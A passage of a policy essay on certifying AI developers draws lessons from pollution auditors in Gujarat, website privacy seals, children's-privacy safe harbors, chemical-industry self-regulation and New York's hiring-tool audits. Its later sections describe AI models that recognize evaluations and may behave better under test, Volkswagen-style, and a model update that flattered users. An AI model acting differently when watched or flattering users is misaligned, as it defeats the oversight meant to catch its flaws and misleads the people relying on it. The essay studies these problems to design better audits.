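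- **Re-checks.** If the regulator repeats one audit in five and always notices poor work, a penalty of just over $1.5 million outweighs that saving. If it notices only half the time, the penalty has to be $3 million.
- **Pooled fees.** Developers pay into a fund, which pays every certifier the same amount. Birch can't undercut Alder on price, but developers that can still choose will choose Birch, because it doesn't make them repair anything.

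### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies is a two-year randomized trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Under rules that looked strict, an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

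The plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the typical plant in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

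Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their reports were especially inaccurate for airborne particles. Auditors put only 7% of plants over the limit, but repeat measurements put 59% over it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while repeat measurements found 19% there.

The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly where the new terms applied, so the improvement came from the terms and not from hiring better people. This is encouraging because some psychologists doubt that auditors closely involved with their clients can be impartial under any rules.

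The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of that figure is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely. An honest audit of an AI developer may similarly change little if the regulator that receives it can't or won't act.

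The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped as soon as accuracy affected auditors' pay, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They measured results for only two years, and warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

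AI audits would be harder to re-check than the audits in Gujarat, where a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. A second AI evaluator could rerun saved tests on the same version of a model, but it couldn't measure whether a company's safeguards were adequate. That is partly a matter of judgment, so two good evaluators might disagree. If their pay depended on agreement, each might report what it expected the other to find.

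A regulator could get around this by testing certifiers on flaws it already knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could have a developer train a hidden flaw into a copy of its model and give the copy to the certifier as if it were the real one. A certifier that repeatedly missed such flaws would have trouble explaining the misses as a difference of opinion.

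### Website seals and the companies that buy them

TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites and charged sites up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site's sign-up form a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

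Sites with a TRUSTe seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests more often than sites without one (5.4% compared with 2.5%). The difference remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. One seal holder made advertising software that could install itself without permission and disguise itself as a printer driver. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

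TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, because a bad site may improve a little and remain worse than average. His study shows which sites held seals but did not measure how certification changed them. SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

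A competitor, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail. Only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal failed, about 1%, though that sample is too small to prove that they were safer than average. As in the example of Alder and Birch, the stricter certifier ended up with less business. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 privacy seals and eventually closed the program to new applicants, while TRUSTe had more than 1,500 members in 2006.

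The same selection could affect a voluntary AI scheme, since a developer that expects many lawsuits has the most to gain from an easy certificate. But the leading AI developers are much better known than most websites, so journalists and researchers would probably notice if the worst of them collected certificates. This check would be weaker for an obscure start-up, or for a danger that is harder for users to notice than junk mail, such as a model's ability to help make a pathogen.

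TRUSTe's early record was also better than its later one. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. AI certifiers will probably start with the most careful developers too, and a good record with those clients will not be evidence of how they treat later ones.

### Certifiers under the children's privacy law

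The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is a closer legal precedent. It restricts the data that websites may collect from children under 13. A website can join a private "safe harbor" program approved by the FTC. The program charges its members fees and checks their compliance, and the FTC then treats them as complying with the rule. This is compliance recognition, as in the EU's AI Code, but through a private certifier.

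TRUSTe ran one of these programs as well as its general seals. In 2014 the FTC charged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised across its programs between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe said that these were less than 10% of the total, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*. It paid $200,000 to settle, or less than $200 for each missed review, which may well be less than it saved by skipping each one.

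New York's Attorney General found a more basic failure in the children's program. TRUSTe scanned its clients' websites for forbidden tracking technology but left out "most or all" of their children's pages, according to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017). When it found trackers, it accepted clients' assurances that the trackers were legal. The investigation began with two former clients, the games company Roblox and the toymaker Hasbro, according to IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*. TRUSTe paid another $100,000 and agreed to scan more thoroughly.

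In 2021 the FTC removed a program for the first time in two decades. It had warned Aristotle International, one of seven approved programs, that it might not be monitoring its members well enough. Aristotle gave an inadequate reply and withdrew after FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. An Aristotle representative told MediaPost that the company had never intentionally broken the standards. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund their own supervisor. The FTC kept the system, but its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) now requires programs to report more about themselves and publish lists of their members.

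These cases show that official approval doesn't guarantee that a certifier checks what it should. They don't show how common poor monitoring was, because regulators investigate the programs they already suspect. California and the EU could repeat the mistake if they approve a certifier's written methods and never check its work. The New York investigators could look for trackers on public web pages, but a regulator checking an AI certifier would need access to the model, as the certifier does.

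### The rules on paper

None of the AI schemes combines the changes that worked in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat trial | SB 813 as signed | EU Code | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | Random draw | Developer | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund, later tied to accuracy | Market-rate fee from the developer, not tied to results | No set fee, but no financial dependence | Rules left to the regulator |
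| Re-checks | 20% of readings | None required | Commission may evaluate the model itself | Regulator may order another audit |
| Penalty for poor work | Lower pay | Loss of designation | None for the evaluator | Loss of license |

The signed text of SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces, lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The ban would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it would not stop Birch from charging every client the same fee and profiting from its reputation for being easy. The reference to market rates is also weak protection, because the market rate can be too low to pay for an honest audit, as it was in Gujarat.

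The rest of SB 813's test closely follows the EU Code's definition of an independent external evaluator, but it leaves out the Code's ban on financial dependence. The criterion is instead whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment. An IVO that earned 80% of its income from one developer might pass in California if it had good internal procedures. That IVO would be much harder to call independent under the Code, although the Code doesn't specify how much income from one client amounts to dependence.

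The 2025 version of SB 813 would have required each certifier to audit its own board, funding and inclusion of civil society every year and send the findings to the Attorney General. Amendments in April 2025 added conflict-of-interest rules that would have required certifiers to disclose their donors and their income from certification. Disclosure is useful, but it only lets the public know that a conflict exists.

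The June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives again included self-audits, alongside stronger measures. The regulator would have had to confirm an IVO's independence before licensing it, and revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky. The regulator could also have ordered extra audits to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This measure comes closest to Gujarat's re-checks, but the developer would have arranged the extra audit, and the draft did not require the developer to use a different IVO.

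The same draft removed most of the pressure that lawsuits could put on certifiers. It gave IVOs immunity over catastrophes except for willful misconduct, and it ruled out willful misconduct by any IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations and the regulator's guidance. It forbade auditors to misrepresent anything important in their reports but set no fine for doing so. Edelman, by contrast, argued that certifiers who issue website seals should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. A compromise would be to let injured people sue a careless IVO up to the limit of a compulsory insurance policy. A small nonprofit could then survive a lawsuit, and its premiums would rise if it did poor work.

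### The case for regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defend private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licenses of those that fail.

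Their answer to the story of Alder and Birch is that Birch would lose its license because its clients would cause too many accidents. They could also point out that TRUSTe went unsupervised for years, and that Gujarat's private auditors did much better work once somebody checked it. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more under the old system. The government would still need its own experts, but checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than carrying out all of them.

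This reply is convincing for harms that happen often. If chatbots certified by Birch gave dangerous advice about gas heaters twice as often as Alder's, a regulator could find out within months. The reply is much less convincing for catastrophes. Suppose developers certified by Alder have a 0.5% chance of causing one each year, and developers certified by Birch have a 2% chance. After ten years, there is a 95% chance that Alder's record is clean and an 82% chance that Birch's is. The regulator would probably see two clean records, although one certifier was allowing four times the risk. It would have to judge certifiers by their tests and procedures, which regulatory markets were supposed to make unnecessary.

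The theory also assumes that companies have to hire a certifier. Under SB 813 or Minnesota's bill, a developer that finds every certifier too strict can go without a certificate, so even a certifier with no competitors has a reason to be lenient. A mandate like Illinois's would remove that pressure, though developers could still pick the most lenient auditor.

### Few evaluators and few customers

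Competition between certifiers may not become a problem for some time, because in 2026 there are hardly enough of them to compete. Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organizations could qualify under SB 813. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's first embedded assessments involve four groups. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by December 31. Testing groups also specialize, so a developer that needs to test whether its model can help someone work with pathogens may find only one or two groups that can do it well.

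This makes the Gujarat reforms harder to copy. The trial began with 42 audit firms, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. A random draw between two AI evaluators would achieve much less, especially if one of them had just worked for the developer's main rival. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and longer assignments would suit AI. A regulator might assign an evaluator for three years and then require a different one.

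A shortage of IVOs also weakens the threat of revoking a license. If only three IVOs were licensed and the government closed one, a third of developers might miss their audit deadlines, so officials would be tempted to issue another warning instead.

However, scarce evaluators can be demanding when the law requires an audit, because a developer that dismisses its auditor may not find another in time. They don't have this advantage under a voluntary scheme.

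Evaluators also have very few possible customers. One that earns all its revenue from three developers in equal shares may have to lay off a third of its staff if it offends one of them. TRUSTe was lenient even though losing any one of its 1,500 members would have hardly affected it, so having many customers doesn't guarantee independence. But relying on a few probably makes things worse. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

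Some restrictions that developers want would increase this dependence. The proposed ban on working inside two developers at once, which Reuters reported, would protect trade secrets but could leave an evaluator with a single customer. Refusing fees wouldn't end the dependence. METR relied on free model queries from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and a developer can withhold free queries as easily as a fee.

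Developers are also paying for much of the field's growth. The money that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest in embedded evaluation could pay to train many of the people regulators need, but it could also produce evaluators whose jobs depend on one developer. A consulting firm has a further conflict if it hopes to sell the same developer other services. American law restricts the services that accountants can sell to companies they audit, and AI regulators could adopt a similar rule before there are more evaluators.

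Grants or a levy on all large developers would be a safer source of money, particularly if a public body distributed it. California's Government Operations Agency would probably need new legislation to collect a levy, but its criteria for IVOs, due by January 2028, could limit the share of income that comes from one client. The limit can't be very low at first, because an evaluator that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord would get at least 17% of its income from one of them. An evaluator with four clients of similar size could meet a limit of 30%, and the agency could lower the limit as more developers begin to buy audits.

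## Box-ticking: what earlier reward schemes produced

Even a certifier with secure funding and no fear of losing clients can check the wrong things. Developers can then earn certificates by box-ticking, which means meeting the formal conditions of a reward without doing the safety work lawmakers hoped for in return. American laws and industry programs have rewarded companies for good practice in other fields for decades, and researchers have measured what some of these rewards achieved.

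### How paperwork replaces safety work

Suppose the developer of the tenant's chatbot has 1,000 hours a month for safety work, and its engineers spend 600 on documented tests and 400 on following up odd complaints from users. A certifier can count the tests but has no good way to measure the follow-up. Once a certificate is worth money, the developer moves 300 hours from complaints to tests. The certifier sees more testing, while the warning about gas heaters goes unread. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described how workers neglect tasks their employer can't measure if it pays for the ones it can.

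The manager in this example means well, but others may not. Krawiec points out in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that American law in many fields reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance program. A company can easily copy the outward signs of such a program, and after a violation a court has trouble telling whether the program worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a program and carry on as before. Its managers may also gain from the misconduct while bearing few of the losses. Honest companies have to add the expected procedures too, even if their own culture already prevents most violations.

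Krawiec counts Arlen and Kraakman among the many scholars who welcomed credit for compliance programs. Arlen and Kraakman's model assumes that courts can distinguish a working program from an imitation, and Krawiec's disagreement with them is largely about that assumption.

Employment discrimination cases suggest that courts often don't try. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to show compliance. They wrote policies, set up grievance procedures and opened equal-opportunity offices. Employment lawyers told their clients that these measures would protect them, then made the same argument to judges. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (not the Edelman who studied website seals) called her account "legal endogeneity" theory, which holds that the organizations a law regulates end up shaping what judges think it requires.

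*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated just because it had such policies. They did this most when they had to decide something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the policies without asking whether they worked. The effect was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited its policies afterward, so the effect of the policies could be smaller than it looks.

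Many of the policies did little good. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that diversity training and networking programs hardly improved the position of women and minorities. Agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for hiring and promotion did increase the number of women and minority managers. Under those agreements, employers were accountable for the results, whereas they could run a training course without changing whom they promoted.

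California's SB 813 could drift the same way, because it makes the mere fact of an audit relevant in court. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned about a "check-the-box" approach to safety when the bill still offered a complete defense. The employment cases suggest that even a much weaker legal reward can grow stronger if judges get used to seeing audits and stop asking what the auditors examined. Judges would be especially tempted to do this with AI, because they can't observe how carefully a company trained its model.

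### Environmental self-policing

Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied facilities that had committed to policing themselves under a US Environmental Protection Agency program. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators gave them less scrutiny, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). Both effects were clear among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of either among those with worse records.

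Regulators therefore don't seem to have relaxed just because a bad polluter made a promise. But the program apparently did little for the facilities that most needed to improve.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their commitments between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

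Rewarding companies with lighter supervision is a problem because supervision is part of what makes them keep their promises. The European Commission, for example, could safely reduce paperwork for signatories of its AI code, but it would be unwise to give up surprise checks on their models. Regulators also can't yet sort AI developers by their compliance records, since most of the relevant laws are new. They would do better to inspect all developers closely for a few years and ease inspections later than to reward developers for signing up.

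### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Companies chose their own goals, assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

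The reward was mainly a better reputation, but a company accused of environmental damage could also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. Developers could use an audit in much the same way under SB 813.

King and Lenox compared toxic emissions at 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it was. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the program. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. This slower improvement was no longer significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that members did worse is weak. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the program had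 not caused.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline.

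To get this figure, they had to separate the effect of the program from the effect of which companies join it. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method with an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may find it cheaper to join Responsible Care, which also makes its Louisiana plant a member. The New Jersey pressure doesn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so a change there probably comes from membership. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, but that would make the program look better than it was. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found an increase of only 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to a plant's size, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but none of these studies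 found that the program reduced pollution on average.

The same program seems to have prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

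The most likely explanation is that companies had good reasons of their own to use the program's advice on accidents. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would probably make good use of a code on protecting its model from thieves. It would have more reason to tick boxes when the harm is spread among strangers and hard to trace, as it may be when a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly dangerous advice.

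From 2005, members of Responsible Care had to get certified by a third party, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* now cites these audits as a reason to trust the industry. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, and it did not cover pollution. Still, the result suggests that outside audits may not be enough to strengthen a weak code.

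The chemical industry still benefited from the program. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after it began, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. King and Lenox suggest that this can happen without real improvement because a common code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. A widely held AI certificate could likewise make a careless developer look like a careful one.

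Responsible Care has been contrasted with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that American nuclear companies created. One scholar has credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It twice shared its assessment of a plant with the federal nuclear regulator, which could then inspect the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry. There are few leading AI developers too, but they compete fiercely, so they probably need a strong regulator even more than nuclear companies did.

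Most of these successes depended on someone outside the company who could check the results and act on them. Nuclear plants had their regulator, employers with hiring goals answered to the government, and facilities kept their self-policing commitments best when inspectors were watching. The fall in chemical accidents is an exception, but those companies had a lot to lose themselves.

### Cybersecurity and anti-terrorism technology

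Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is one of the closest models for an AI safe harbor. If hackers steal customers' personal data, a company can defend itself against certain lawsuits by proving that it had a written security program and followed it. The program has to "reasonably conform" to a recognized framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and suit the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. When a framework changes, companies have a year to update their programs.

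The law doesn't require an outside audit. The company must prove its case only after a breach, when its lawyers can hire an expert to describe the program favorably. But proving that it *followed* the program is harder than producing a certificate. If the program required staff to install urgent updates within a week, and hackers entered through a flaw that staff had ignored for five months, the defense should fail.

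Other states have set different terms. Utah's 2021 law denies the defense to a company that knew about a threat, failed to act in a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. Connecticut's law of the same year protects companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. Texas passed a similar law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. In 2024 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader bill because it would have protected companies that only "substantially" complied with a standard, and so encouraged them to do the minimum.

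There is little evidence on whether any of these laws improved security. Few court decisions have applied them, and companies may adopt a framework because insurers and large customers demand it. So legislators who cite Ohio as a success are mostly praising the design of its law.

Under the federal SAFETY Act of 2002, the government examines products much more closely. Congress feared that companies would not sell anti-terrorism technology if one attack could bankrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security can "designate" a product or service, which limits the seller's liability to an agreed amount of insurance and rules out punitive damages. A second level, certification, adds a presumption that the seller has a complete defense, which a plaintiff can overcome only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the application.

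Sellers have to submit a lot of technical evidence in return. The department considers scientific studies of whether the technology works, and it reviews the design and the seller's hazard analysis before certifying the technology. It also considers whether the seller would probably hold the technology back without protection. No AI bill described so far has a similar test, although one would help avoid rewarding developers for access they already planned to give. Designations usually last five to eight years and end automatically if the seller changes the technology in a way that could make it significantly less safe or effective.

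This looks much less like box-ticking, but nobody knows how well it works. The protection applies only after the government declares that an attack was an act of terrorism, and no court has tested it fully. The nearest case followed the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, when a gunman fired on a concert from an MGM Resorts hotel. A security company at the concert had SAFETY Act certification, and MGM sued more than 1,000 victims to establish that the act protected MGM from their claims. It agreed to settle for up to $800 million before any court decided the question. The case also shows how a company may try to use a certificate for a contractor's services to block claims about its own conduct.

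### New York City's audits of hiring software

The best evidence of box-ticking in AI comes from a New York City law. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Complying brings them no legal protection, but they face the same temptation as companies in a reward scheme to do only what the auditor checks.

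The auditor mainly calculates how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.7. The law requires the employer to publish that number, but not to fix the tool or stop using it. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

Employers can also decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Under the city's rules, it covers only tools that replace human judgment or largely determine the result, so a company can say that its recruiters treat the software's score as one factor among several. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell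 whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or doesn't use a covered tool.

The city rarely checked whether companies complied. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

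New York's rule required a simple calculation that auditors could do with a fixed formula, yet many employers published nothing. A law that required a judgment about catastrophic risk would be even easier to evade without determined enforcement.

### Why AI certificates may go stale faster

A chemical plant changes little in the year after its audit, but an AI developer can change its model overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that its standard tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, and that it had no specific test for flattery. If a certificate issued before the update had remained valid, it would have described a model that was no longer in use.

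Customers change models too. The landlord might give the chatbot new instructions, connect it to the building's maintenance system or train it further on his own records. Any of these could make its advice more dangerous, even if the developer does nothing.

Tests also lose their value as models change. If the questions leak into training data, a model may learn the answers without becoming safer. Models can also become too capable for a test. If a model fails every exercise in a cyberattack test, a certifier might conclude that it can't help with a serious attack. Two years later, a new model might pass them all, and the certifier could no longer use the test to tell a moderately dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one. The certifier would need harder exercises, but revising a standard written into a regulation may take longer than releasing another model.

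The hardest problem is that models increasingly recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and published the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can earn a certificate that doesn't reflect how it behaves with customers.

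Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions certification because their software detected laboratory tests and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn to detect tests without anyone at the developer intending it, and penalties for fraud would not deter that.

The 96% figure doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests. A model may consider that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. It may also suspect a test when it talks to real customers, and so have no reason to treat them differently. A certifier would need to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use, or interfere with its ability to tell them apart. Without either check, good results from a standard set of test conversations are weak evidence.

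### Rules that make box-ticking harder

Legislators could make a certificate lapse when the model changes materially, as a SAFETY Act designation does. If the developer decides which changes are material, it will be tempted to call most updates minor. If every update counts, the rule may discourage repairs. Suppose a safety patch costs $50,000 to make, but releasing it ends the certificate and requires a new $1 million audit. The developer has a strong reason to hold the patch until its next big release, leaving users exposed until then.

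A better rule would have the certifier rerun a short set of tests after every update and order a full audit if the results shifted. The developer could release an urgent safety patch at once and keep its protection for, say, 30 days while the certifier checked it. The tests would catch many changes, but they might have missed the GPT-4o update, since the available tests did not measure flattery. The certifier should therefore also review user complaints after an update. The EU code's exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one needs the same caution, because it also depends on what somebody chose to measure.

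Regulators could give developers more credit for deeper access, which would especially help outside testers study whether models recognize that they are being tested. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. Outsiders can't repeat that experiment through a chat window, so a scheme that gives the same credit for any kind of access will reward tests that a model can recognize as tests.

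But developers can also treat access as a box to tick. If a regulator takes 10% off a fine for black-box access and 30% for white-box access, a developer could claim the full 30% by opening the model's internals for two days to a team that needs a month to build its tools. Responsible Care had the same weakness, because its codes listed things to do but didn't specify results. The regulator should ask the evaluators whether they had enough access and time to answer their question, and reduce the credit if they say no. That gives evaluators some power over the developer, which is useful as long as the developer can't replace them for saying no.

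Giving credit only for fixing what testers find would repair the main defect of New York's law and give developers a financial reason to repair hazards, as the earlier numerical example showed. The risk is that a developer could fix the model's answers to the test questions without removing the hazard. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 200 questions about household dangers and gets unsafe answers to 20 of them, or 10%. If the tester hands over all 200 questions, the developer can train the model to answer those safely and little else. The tester should hand over only enough examples to explain the problem, and later ask 200 new questions about boilers, chimneys and camping stoves. If the chatbot still gives unsafe answers to 9% of them, the developer hasn't earned the credit.

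This remedy may also punish developers that choose good testers. Suppose one developer hires a thorough team that finds 12 hazards, and the developer repairs 10 of them before release. Another hires a weak team that finds none. If the rule requires developers to fix everything, the second developer gets full credit and the first gets none. The regulator could give the first developer partial credit if the remaining two hazards are not severe and it publishes a plan for them. The regulator should also refuse credit to the second developer until another tester has confirmed the clean result.

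**Published findings** let outsiders check whether a scheme works. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because a separate federal law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions. They say their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries, and argue that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies. AI has no equivalent of the emissions register. A legislature could create one by requiring all developers, certified or not, to report serious incidents in a standard form. Researchers could then compare certified models with uncertified ones.

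New York's experience suggests that publication on a company's own website isn't enough. A public register should list every developer that claims the reward, the models it covers, what the testers examined and what they found. A developer that believes a rule doesn't apply to it should have to say so in the register and explain why. Testers would still need to withhold some details, such as instructions for getting a model to help with a pathogen, but they could publish how serious each problem was and whether the developer had fixed it. Publication also gives plaintiffs more evidence, so some developers will refuse a voluntary scheme that requires it. A legislature may reasonably choose to lose those developers rather than protect them without publishing the results.

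Finally, a developer that conceals a hazard from the auditor, such as the one in the engineer's email about gas appliances, could lose its protection. Utah's rule goes further by requiring a company that knows of a threat to act on it as well as admit it. An AI law should do the same, or a developer could disclose 300 hazards in an appendix, fix none of them and remain protected.

A penalty for concealment gives companies another reason not to look for problems, because they can't conceal what they don't know. It works best if the developer also has to give testers free access to complaints and incident reports, which makes it harder for the developer to stay ignorant. The tenant must also have a way to discover the concealment. If a judge dismisses her case as soon as the developer produces its certificate, her lawyer will never see the email. Before deciding whether the protection applies,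 the court should let her request documents about what the developer knew and what it told the auditor. This would make dismissal slower and more expensive, and so make the reward less attractive to developers, but without those documents courts could enforce the rule against concealment only when somebody had already exposed the developer.
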